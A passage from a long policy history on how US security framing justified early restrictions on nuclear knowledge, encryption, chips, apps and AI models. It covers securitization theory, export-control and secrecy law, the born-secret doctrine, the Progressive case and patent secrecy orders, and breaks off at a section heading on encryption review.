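# How security framing has let governments restrict technologies before harm occurred

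## What it means to restrict a technology on security grounds before harm

Governments usually regulate a technology after it has injured people, but they have restricted a smaller group of technologies early because officials treated their spread as a danger to the state. In the United States, that group includes nuclear knowledge, encryption, fast computers, virus research, advanced chips, foreign-owned apps and, since 2026, AI models. In each case, officials used security framing, which means presenting a technology as a threat to the safety of the state so that unusual or faster controls seem justified.

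American drug law shows the ordinary pattern, in which restriction follows harm. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. The medicine killed more than 100 people in 15 states. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the bottle contained none. The agency would have had no case if the company had labelled it a "solution".

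A bill to replace the 1906 drug law stalled in Congress for five years until the deaths led lawmakers to pass it, according to the FDA's history, *Part II*. From June 1938, a manufacturer had to prove a new drug safe before selling it. The law thus restricted every later drug without waiting for it to cause harm, and Ballentine credits it with sparing the country a thalidomide disaster on the scale of Germany's and Britain's.

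### Three meanings of "before harm"

An anticipatory restriction is a binding limit that a government imposes before anyone has shown that the feared harm happened. "Before" can have three meanings here, and the seven cases differ in which one applies. In the strict sense, the technology has harmed nobody. In the second, an adversary does not yet have the technology, even if others have already caused harm with it. In the third, nobody has shown that harm occurred in the particular way the rule is meant to prevent, even though similar harm has happened in other ways.

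| Case | What had already happened | In what sense the limit came early |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear knowledge, from 1946 | Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities | No other state had the bomb |
| Encryption, 1970s to 1990s | Armies had used ciphers for centuries | Strong encryption had not reached most of the foreigners whom US agencies wanted to overhear |
| Fast computers and satellites | Governments had put both to military use | Rival states lacked equipment of the same performance |
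| Bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012 | The natural virus had killed people | The laboratory-adapted virus had injured nobody |
| Advanced chips, since 2022 | Chips were in everyday use everywhere | China could not yet make the most advanced ones |
| Telecom equipment, TikTok, connected cars | Foreign states had stolen American data by other means | The government had no public proof of injury through the product it restricted |
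| AI models, 2023 to 2026 | AI systems had already done several kinds of damage | Only certain adversaries and certain misuses still lay ahead |

Only the bird flu research meets the strict test, and even there the natural virus was already known to kill people. Nuclear secrecy, the most thorough of the seven regimes, followed the deadliest single use of any technology on the list. These cases mostly show that governments can act before a rival catches up, which is easier to justify than acting before harm. Nobody in 1946 had to argue that an atomic bomb could kill, but to justify a rule against a foreign-owned app, or the June 2026 order against two AI models, officials have to forecast what somebody will do with a product that millions of people use without incident.

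### How an issue becomes a security matter

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security matter that warrants exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its fullest early statement in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their account, a securitizing actor, such as a president, a general or a body of scientists, presents something as an existential threat to a referent object. The referent object is whatever needs protection, traditionally the nation-state. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. Acceptance opens the way to exceptional measures outside ordinary politics, such as secrecy or bypassing normal procedure. The theory treats the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action. *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction from E-International Relations, repeats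 the book's comparisons to placing a bet, making a promise and naming a ship.

Securitization theory does not address whether the danger is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) state in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that successful securitization shows only that the portrayal of a threat persuaded people. The theory can therefore help explain why a restriction passed, but judging whether the restriction was warranted requires evidence about the technology.

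The weakest part of the original account is the audience. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the research that followed the book, finds little in that account about who the audience is or how an observer could tell that it had agreed. Some researchers treat a change of policy as the sign of agreement, but policies change by degrees. There may also be several audiences at once. In 2003 Tony Blair, then British prime minister, failed to win public support for invading Iraq but still obtained the vote he needed in Parliament. The distinction between moral support and a formal mandate matters a good deal for technology, where the people whose consent counts may be a congressional committee, a few agency heads or a panel of judges, even if the public is indifferent or unaware.

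Some scholars also reject the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics, and export licensing illustrates their point. Licensing officers routinely process applications under a permanent statute. Their work looks exceptional only when compared with the procedures other regulators must follow.

Framings also differ in the kind of danger they describe. Threat-based framing describes a direct danger to survival, usually from an adversary, and supports urgent defence, secrecy and wide discretion for the state. Risk-based framing describes conditions that could lead to harm, often without an enemy, and supports precautions such as safety margins, monitoring and resilience. In ordinary politics, officials simply weigh the issue against other goods. For example, if an AI model could help someone design a pathogen, an official who worries that a hostile state will steal the model is using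 threat-based framing. An official who worries that any user might misuse it, and wants tests before release, is using risk-based framing. Both framings can apply to the same model, but they lead to quite different rules.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied this scheme to 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, CNN, and *The New York Times*. They marked up passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", some drawn from the theory and others added after a first reading. Software counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

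Across the 25 texts, "security" appeared 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, compared with 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary". The emphasis differed between institutions. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised Congress and the President, the shares were 3.34% and 10.67%. Most of the technical organizations named humanity as what needed protection, a pattern known as macrosecuritization. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, did so in its 2023 statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By contrast, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, cast the United States as the defender of the "free world" against China. Two of the texts contained no security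 framing.

These numbers support only weak conclusions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells selected government documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the prominence of "security" is partly an effect of the selection. The press sample covers only two outlets, and the pooled totals give a long report far more weight than a one-sentence statement. The researchers suspected that the first Trump administration leaned towards threats and the Biden administration towards risks, but they called the evidence inconclusive, and a 2020 Trump order on federal use of AI did not fit the pattern. They also did not measure whether any audience was persuaded. They prefer risk-based framing because they think it is more sustainable and more conducive to international agreement, but this is a political argument that the counts cannot settle.

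They are more useful on which measures need security framing in the first place. A duty to report how a company trains and tests a large model fits within ordinary politics, they argue, because drug makers and aircraft makers already live with similar duties. A regime in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI system above some level of capability would probably need securitization first. They also point out that a narrow national motive can have wider benefits. If Washington forced AI companies to guard their model weights against China, criminals would find them harder to steal too. (Model weights are the numbers learned in training which, with the model's design, let anyone with enough computing power run it.)

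### The legal tools

Classification is the oldest American instrument in this history. Once an official classifies information, disclosing it becomes punishable. Donohue (2026), in *The National Security Administrative State*, traces the modern system to a 1940 order covering military and naval equipment, installations and documents. A 1942 wartime regulation extended the system to any information that could endanger national security. Under current rules, if someone challenges a classification, the official who made it must be able to describe in writing the damage that disclosure would do. Nuclear information has a parallel system. Since 1946, the law has kept information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material secret, as "restricted data," unless the government has declassified it.

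Most private technology falls outside the classification system and is restricted mainly through export controls, which require a government licence before an item, software or technical knowledge goes to a foreign country or person. The Commerce Department handles dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the State Department handles arms. Jones (2021), in *Trading Emerging Technologies*, describes how the control lists set technical thresholds, with "catch-all" rules for unlisted goods headed for a military user or a weapons programme. Commerce's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has said that a technology may deserve stricter control if a "present or potential application" threatens national security. The word "potential" allows BIS to act before any harm occurs. It also leaves room for motives other than security, and Jones suspected that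 recent American policy aimed less at keeping weapons from dangerous hands than at preserving an economic lead.

If an engineer in California shows controlled design files to a colleague who is a foreign national, the law treats the release as an export to the colleague's home country, even though the files never cross a border. The employer may need a licence for this "deemed export", so a trade rule can limit which projects a laboratory's foreign staff may work on.

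Commerce can also impose a control without a public rule by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that it now needs a licence for a given product or customer. For emerging technologies, Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, expressly allows such interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export". Competitors may learn of the letter only if the recipient discloses it.

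The remaining tool is the review of foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. In 2018, Congress expanded CFIUS's reach, rewrote export law, and tied the two together. Jones explains that once the Commerce Department controls an emerging technology for export, it automatically counts as a "critical technology" for investment review, so one listing decision restricts both who may buy the product and who may invest in the firm that makes it.

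### Why security rules move faster

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an ordinary American regulator must publish a proposed rule, take public comments and answer them before the rule binds anyone. A court can later strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious". Claussen and Meyer (2025), in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'*, report that courts set aside agency action in 192 of 246 challenges during the first Trump administration, mostly on such grounds.

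The *Administrative Procedure Act* lifts the notice-and-comment duty to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function". Donohue shows that the security departments fought hard for this exemption. In 1939 the Secretary of War, Harry Woodring, told Congress that the proposed procedures would produce "a hopeless tangle of red tape". President Roosevelt vetoed an earlier version of the law, partly because it did not shield civilian agencies with defence work, citing Commerce as one example. Congress still meant the exemption to be narrow. The Senate committee confined "foreign affairs" to cases where public rulemaking would "clearly provoke definitely undesirable international consequences". But by the 1950s the Defense Department was describing all of its regulations as incident to its military function. In the 1970s the Administrative Conference of the United States,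 an official body that advises on agency procedure, recommended that Congress replace the blanket exemption with a smaller one for matters that are properly secret, but the blanket exemption remains in the Act.

Export control has its own, wider exemption. The *Administrative procedure* section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's export functions from notice-and-comment rules and, with narrow exceptions, from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but it cannot bring the more common challenge that the agency ignored evidence or reasoned badly. The President must give two congressional committees advance notice of changes to the regulations, with reasons, but the public has no right to that notice.

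Export controls would keep their speed however courts settle the recent dispute over the older exemption, because their own exemption comes from a separate statute. In March 2025, a State Department determination declared that all federal control over people, goods, data and technology crossing the border is a foreign affairs function. Claussen and Meyer expect courts to reject so broad a reading, but Donohue finds judges moving in the opposite direction.

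Security agencies usually do not have to seek public comment on a control, but Congress required this slower step in the 2018 Act's process for identifying emerging and foundational technologies. Commerce asked for views on fourteen broad categories, including AI, in November 2018 and on foundational technologies in 2020. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Export controls on emerging and foundational technologies still not in place*, later relayed a congressional commission's complaint that Commerce had taken no further action. The comment period may not have caused the delay, because nobody had a settled definition of "emerging" to begin with. Controls on hacking tools show more clearly that public comment can stop or improve a control. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict "intrusion software". When Washington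 published draft rules for comment, Jones reports, industry objected so strongly that the government withdrew them and went back to negotiate wide exemptions.

A government can impose a control quickly at home, but getting other countries to adopt it takes longer. A contributor to *Export Control as National Security Policy*, a 2023 discussion in Issues in Science and Technology, estimated that harmonizing a control internationally takes two years or more. Jones adds that allied governments have mostly declined to list new technologies whose military use was still unclear.

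Secret evidence further lightens the government's burden. For example, the law on terrorist designations lets a court uphold a listing based on classified material that the government submits. The search for emerging technologies under the 2018 Act also draws on classified intelligence. A firm that cannot see the evidence struggles to rebut it, and outsiders cannot check later whether the forecast was sound.

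Courts have generally tolerated security restrictions imposed before harm occurs. In 1948 the Supreme Court said it would be "intolerable" for judges to overturn presidential decisions based on secret reports that the judges could not see. In 1981 it called foreign policy and national security "rarely proper subjects for judicial intervention". The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the President when he personally takes the final step.

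Donohue sees the courts' deference weakening. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must interpret statutes for themselves and need not accept an agency's reading. Months later a federal appeals court relied on that decision to rule that the Treasury had exceeded its powers when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, open-source software that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. But that case was about the meaning of a statute, while early restrictions tend to rest on predictive judgment, a government's forecast of future harm, which a court may accept without proof that the harm has occurred. *Loper Bright* did not change deference to such forecasts, and the Supreme Court relied on that deference in January 2025 when it upheld the law against TikTok.

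## Nuclear secrecy: knowledge that is secret from the moment it exists

American physicists began to keep nuclear research secret in 1940, six years before Congress passed a law requiring it. The idea came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more. He patented the chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reports that leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and suspected Szilard of wanting money. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

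### Physicists try to keep quiet

In January 1939 word reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Szilard, who had moved there, pressed Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work quiet. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard wanted to assume it would work and prepare for it.

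A chain reaction was possible only if each splitting atom released enough new neutrons to split others. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was studying the same question, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on a policy. No cable had come by March, when the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had the same result but asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing it. On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled a proposal to Paris. Laboratories would send papers to journals to establish who was first, the journals would hold them back, and cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington promised to join.

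Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact. His team believed in open science, feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke the agreement, and doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of German hands. They had also seen an American news release that wrongly described their discovery as confirming one already announced in Washington. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official 1945 account for the US government, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, but the French cable cites the news release. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

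Szilard tried again on a smaller scale. In February 1940 he held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. That spring, Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons inside a reactor. Fermi lost his temper at the suggestion of hiding the measurement, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold it. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could fuel a bomb.

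Then in June the *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley paper describing the first step towards that element, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a National Research Council committee, wrote to journal editors proposing that his committee see fission papers before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed on fission, without any government participation. Breit's plan required less trust than the 1939 pact because it relied on a few editors, and it promised authors credit for the original date. France was also falling to Germany at the time. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The withheld papers appeared in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

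German scientists mismeasured carbon later in 1940, rejected it, and turned to the rare isotope deuterium, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Withholding it also left French and British researchers committed to deuterium.

### Secret unless released

When the war ended, the Army's bomb project still held nearly all of this knowledge under military secrecy. The first plan for peacetime, Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945, was fairly liberal. It called for free dissemination of basic scientific information and let a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission restrict only "related technical" information, under the existing Espionage Act. In April 1946 McMahon's committee abandoned the distinction between the two kinds of information as unworkable. It renamed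 the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information" and created the category of restricted data. Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, traced these changes in a study for the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined "restricted data" as "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power from it, except data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided could be published without harming "the common defense and security".

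The 1946 Act reversed the usual default, in which information stays open until an official classifies it. Under the Act, information is secret because of its subject alone, and it stays secret until an official releases it. The definition also does not mention who produced the data. On the Commission's reading, an engineer who worked out a better way to enrich uranium at home, without seeing a government document, would have created a secret that she could not lawfully pass on. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret" or "born classified". In 1967 the New York City Bar Association used the phrase "born free" to describe data in every other field of national defence.

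The penalties for disclosing the data depended on the person's state of mind. Someone who intended to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Someone who only had "reason to believe" that the data would injure the country or help a foreign one faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Having the idea was not an offence, and Department of Energy witnesses later confirmed to the House committee that merely possessing the data was not one either.

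Congress put even tighter limits on material. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country (plutonium, enriched uranium and anything similar) and compensated anyone who had held some. It also owned every plant able to make enough for a bomb. Private citizens needed a licence to transfer mined uranium ore. Inventors could not patent anything useful solely for making fissionable material or nuclear weapons, and had to report such inventions to the Commission within 60 days.

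### Why Congress accepted so wide a rule

The "restricted data" category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 mostly continued existing secrecy. Everything about the bomb project, including its existence, had been secret until the day of the Hiroshima bombing. Congress did not have to take information away from anyone who was already using it.

News of Soviet espionage in the United States and Canada also helped, because it broke in January and February, while the committee was holding hearings. Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013), a month-by-month account by the historian Alex Wellerstein, dates the new secrecy clause to April. Many House members wanted to go further and proposed returning the whole project to the Army for five years. The bill survived one motion to send it back to committee by only nine votes. Scientists who disliked the secrecy clause therefore depended on McMahon's committee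 to defend the bill against something worse.

No private nuclear industry existed to object. The New York City Bar Association later argued that Congress had never clearly faced the question of private data, because important private research began only after 1954. This is probably right about most members, but Secretary of War Robert Patterson had told the committee that the Espionage Act did not cover military information "discovered or developed by private persons". His testimony is some of the best evidence for the Commission's broad reading, though it shows only that one witness described a gap, not that Congress meant to fill it.

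### Industry arrives

By 1953 companies wanted access to reactor technology, and in 1954 Congress replaced the Act. A firm could now obtain restricted data in specified fields if it followed the Commission's security rules. Inventors could patent enrichment and reactor technology, but not weapons. The test for releasing data also loosened slightly. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* allows publication "without undue risk", which implies that some risk is acceptable. The government kept ownership of nuclear fuel until 1964. The definition of restricted data hardly changed, except that it now mentioned the design of weapons as well as their manufacture.

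A problem arose when companies began to produce sensitive knowledge of their own. In 1960 several American firms wanted to work on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the kind of uranium needed for bombs from the rest. Private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research. The Commission feared that centrifuges would let a government produce this uranium in small plants that were easy to hide, so in 1961 it extended its security rules to firms that were not seeking access to government data.

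In 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff drafted a regulation that stated the doctrine openly. Under the draft, restricted data included information from a person who "may never have been engaged in any Government atomic energy activity". Wayne Barrett of the Justice Department doubted that Congress had granted such a power, because he would have expected Congress to mention so drastic a step. The New York City Bar Association called the draft unconstitutional. The Commission revised it several times, shelved it in 1969, and went back to negotiating contracts in which a company accepted secrecy rules without receiving any money. It used this method with the laser fusion research that KMS Industries, a Michigan company, had begun with its own funds. The contracts let the Commission control private work without asking a court whether it had the power to demand that control.

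### The Progressive case

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Morland had read published material and questioned scientists to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. The Department replied that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued. The government did not argue that Morland had stolen documents or had access to classified ones.

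On 26 March Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical portions of the hydrogen bomb article. An order that stops publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, is among the hardest to obtain from an American court. In 1931 the Supreme Court suggested that a government might block publication of troop movements in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in that case asked whether publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren held that the article met this test and resembled a report of troop movements. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, since no comparable statute had applied to the Pentagon Papers.

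The government's evidence of harm was a forecast. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, because a country would also need a large industrial base and a team of skilled scientists. He thought the article "could possibly" let a medium-sized nation move faster by avoiding approaches that don't work. Only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test, which he took as a sign that the basic concepts were hard to find. Yet in his formal findings, issued two days later, he wrote that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage". The evidence in his opinion supports the earlier, weaker wording much better.

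Warren relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". A mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage free speech, but a later court could correct it, whereas a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This is a serious argument for precaution when an error could not be reversed. However, Warren set no minimum probability of disaster, and without one the same reasoning could justify suppressing almost any fact about nuclear weapons.

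The injunction lasted about six months. In September newspapers published a letter containing similar information by Charles Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons, and the government gave up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) simply dismissed the appeal on 1 October. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* recounts that *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November. No government has since shown publicly that the article helped anyone build a bomb.

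The lawsuit also damaged the secret it was meant to protect. Government weapons experts were normally forbidden to confirm or deny such articles, but to win the case, the government had to show that Morland was right. The Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, swore publicly that the article correctly described, in general, the basic principles of the weapon. At hearings in 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey suggested that the threat of using the law was now more powerful than the law itself. The Department's deputy general counsel answered that this "may very well be true".

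Because the appeal ended without a decision, no higher court has ruled on whether the government may restrict nuclear information that a private person creates. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose article the House committee reprinted, argued that Congress in 1954 had thought of restricted data as something the government owned and handed out. She concluded that if the Act covered private ideas, it almost certainly violated the First Amendment, because it restricted far more speech than the truly dangerous kind. Warren found the statute neither vague nor overbroad, but he did not address the born-secret doctrine by name. Secrecy News (2001) noted that the doctrine's constitutionality was still untested two decades later.

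### Laser enrichment

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. In 1992 Australian scientists developed SILEX, a process that separates the isotopes with lasers. Silex Systems, the company behind it, says in *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology* that the American and Australian governments classified the technology in June 2001, a year after signing an agreement meant to help bring it to market in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* calls SILEX "the rarest of birds" in American classification policy, because the government had neither owned nor controlled the information.

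It was rare but not unique. Secrecy News corrected its account after Energy Department officials recalled the KMS laser fusion work and at least one other laser enrichment process. As early as 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission had published a notice telling "any person" who demonstrated a new separation method to report it and receive instructions on secrecy.

Some firms now plan for their work to be classified. LIS Technologies, an American laser enrichment company, told Science Times (2025) that it expected the government to classify its work once it could enrich uranium in "practical quantities". It was already converting its building in Tennessee for secret work and applying for security clearances. A company that wants government contracts and an operating licence has little reason to challenge the doctrine in court, which helps explain why nobody has settled the question.

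Classification has not stopped efforts to commercialize laser enrichment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a SILEX plant in North Carolina despite objections from the Federation of American Scientists and others that the process itself could help weapons spread. Its developers never built the plant, but in March 2026 the regulator published a draft environmental review for another, a $1.76 billion project in Paducah, Kentucky. *Secrets and Shortcuts* (2026), an article in the opinion magazine CounterPunch, complains that the whole public record of the 2001 decision is five sentences long. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the secrecy reduces the danger or mainly hides it from critics.

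### What secrecy cost and what it achieved

Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union, its main target, from learning how to build the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and they tested a close copy in August 1949. Most of the important espionage took place during the war, under stricter secrecy than the Act imposed, so the leak was hardly the Act's fault. But by the time the Act took effect, the Soviets already had the most valuable secrets behind the monopoly it protected.

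Britain, an ally, had a harder time getting American nuclear secrets. It had contributed scientists and early research to the wartime project, but the 1946 Act barred exchanges even on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards existed. The American proposal for such safeguards, the Baruch Plan, was never adopted. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed limited sharing of some restricted data, and the 1954 Act allowed more, but full cooperation on weapons returned only in 1958. The cutoff delayed Britain and made it repeat expensive work, but did not stop it from getting the bomb.

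Some of the people harmed by secrecy were Americans. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the bomb project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent. A presidential advisory committee reported in 1995 that officials had kept records of human radiation experiments secret partly because they feared embarrassment and lawsuits. In December 1949, the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret test, and people living downwind did not learn of it until 1986. Although neither secret protected the country from a foreign bomb, both lasted because the system that guarded weapon designs could also hide misconduct, and because the people with the most reason to object did not know what had happened.

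Secrecy also hindered research. In 1948 the Commission opened most basic physics and biology research but kept work on uranium and plutonium secret, which in effect prohibited unclassified work on reactors. Much laser fusion research stayed secret until the 1990s, when Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released most of it, along with a full list of American nuclear tests and the size of the plutonium stockpile. According to a Federation of American Scientists review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, her programme was the largest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth report of 1945. Her successors became more secretive again, though they could not take back what she had published.

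The case for secrecy is that it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Only about ten states have ever built them, far fewer than many people feared in the 1950s and 1960s. Warren's point about the hydrogen bomb also has some merit, since a government that avoids a few years of failed experiments may get a weapon before diplomacy or a change of leadership can stop it. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no real secrets, but he said of the hydrogen bomb, "this time we have a real secret to protect." He gave the same opinion under oath for the government in 1979.

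The case against crediting secrecy with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is that a bomb requires material very few countries can make. From 1964 to 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory had a few young physicists with no weapons experience try to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design but had no way to make the plutonium. The small number of nuclear states is also weak evidence that secrecy worked, because treaties, inspections, alliances and export controls were limiting the spread at the same time, and many governments capable of building a bomb decided they did not want one.

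Material probably mattered more than knowledge of how a basic bomb works, but some knowledge was valuable because it showed how to make the material. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist employed by a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its weapons. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Commission had worried about centrifuges in 1960, and its reasons for wanting secrecy were sound. But the designs Khan took came from a European programme, which the Atomic Energy Act did not cover.

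## Encryption: secrecy orders, export licences and their defeat

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. A key's length is measured in binary digits, or bits. Each added bit can be 0 or 1, so it doubles the number of possible keys and the work of trying them all.

Ciphers are harder for a government to control than nuclear bombs, because they need only mathematics and something to compute with, rather than plutonium or enriched uranium that can be guarded. For most of the twentieth century this hardly mattered, because almost everyone who used strong ciphers worked for an army, a foreign ministry or an intelligence service. American export law therefore put cipher equipment on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of goods that are "inherently military in character". The National Research Council's *A Brief History of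 Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, advised on the export licences. By the 1970s banks and computer companies wanted ciphers too, and university researchers had begun to invent them.

### A letter to the engineers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange messages. Public-key cryptography let anyone publish one key for scrambling messages and keep a second, private key for unscrambling them, so strangers could communicate securely. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material. According to its internal history, quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency nevertheless regarded the technique as classified.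 This was close to the born-secret doctrine of nuclear law, but Congress had passed no such law for ciphers.

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the professional society that had published Hellman's papers, to warn that the society and its authors might be breaking the arms export rules. He listed the issues in which Hellman's articles had appeared. Reporters from *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA, though the National Research Council describes his warning as unofficial.

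Hellman and two of his students were due to present new work at a conference at Cornell University that October. Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, concluded that neither the classification rules nor the Atomic Energy Act covered it. The Arms Export Control Act might cover it if a talk counted as an export, but it was unclear whether a prosecution would survive a First Amendment challenge. Schwartz promised that Stanford would defend Hellman but said it could not go to jail for him. On Schwartz's advice, Hellman, who had a secure job, read the students' papers while they stood silently on the stage, and nobody was prosecuted.

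In May 1978 the Justice Department sided with the researchers on the main point, telling the President's science adviser in a memorandum that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required a licence to publish privately developed ideas about cryptography. The State Department still kept the rules for another eighteen years. The House Committee on Government Operations reprinted the memorandum in its 1980 hearings.

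### How a secrecy order works

The NSA's legal authority was stronger when an inventor applied for a patent. An applicant must describe an invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it, and the Patent Office normally publishes the description. Congress let the government block publication during both world wars and made the power permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), one reason for the timing was that the coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended the wartime orders and released the inventions they covered.

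Patent Office staff with security clearances compare each application with a list of sensitive fields. The current list is classified, but the 1971 version included solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons. If an application matches, a defence agency inspects it and decides whether disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". If the agency decides that it would, the Patent Office issues a secrecy order, a role that one of its officials described to the House committee as "basically ministerial".

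The order suspends the patent and forbids the inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention from disclosing it. At the time of the hearings, a violation could bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. An order lasts one year, but an agency can renew it indefinitely. The Federal Register (2025) distinguishes orders that mainly prevent unlawful exports, orders that treat the application as classified, and general orders for everything else.

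An inventor may ask the agency to withdraw the order and may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but a danger that nobody has explained is hard to rebut. The inventor may also claim compensation, a right that the House committee's report called "more illusory than real". Few private inventors have gone to court, so judges have barely examined whether the orders are unconstitutional prior restraints.

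Most secrecy orders cover work that the government did or paid for. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to defence agencies and issued 243 orders, 200 of them on applications that already carried classification markings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the latest official count, 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, but none on a private inventor. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025, with 18 new orders on private inventors.

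The system covers only people who apply for a patent before they publish. Nestor argues that this gap widened in 2013, when a new patent law made it easier for inventors to publish first, particularly abroad, and still claim their rights.

### Davida, Nicolai and voluntary review

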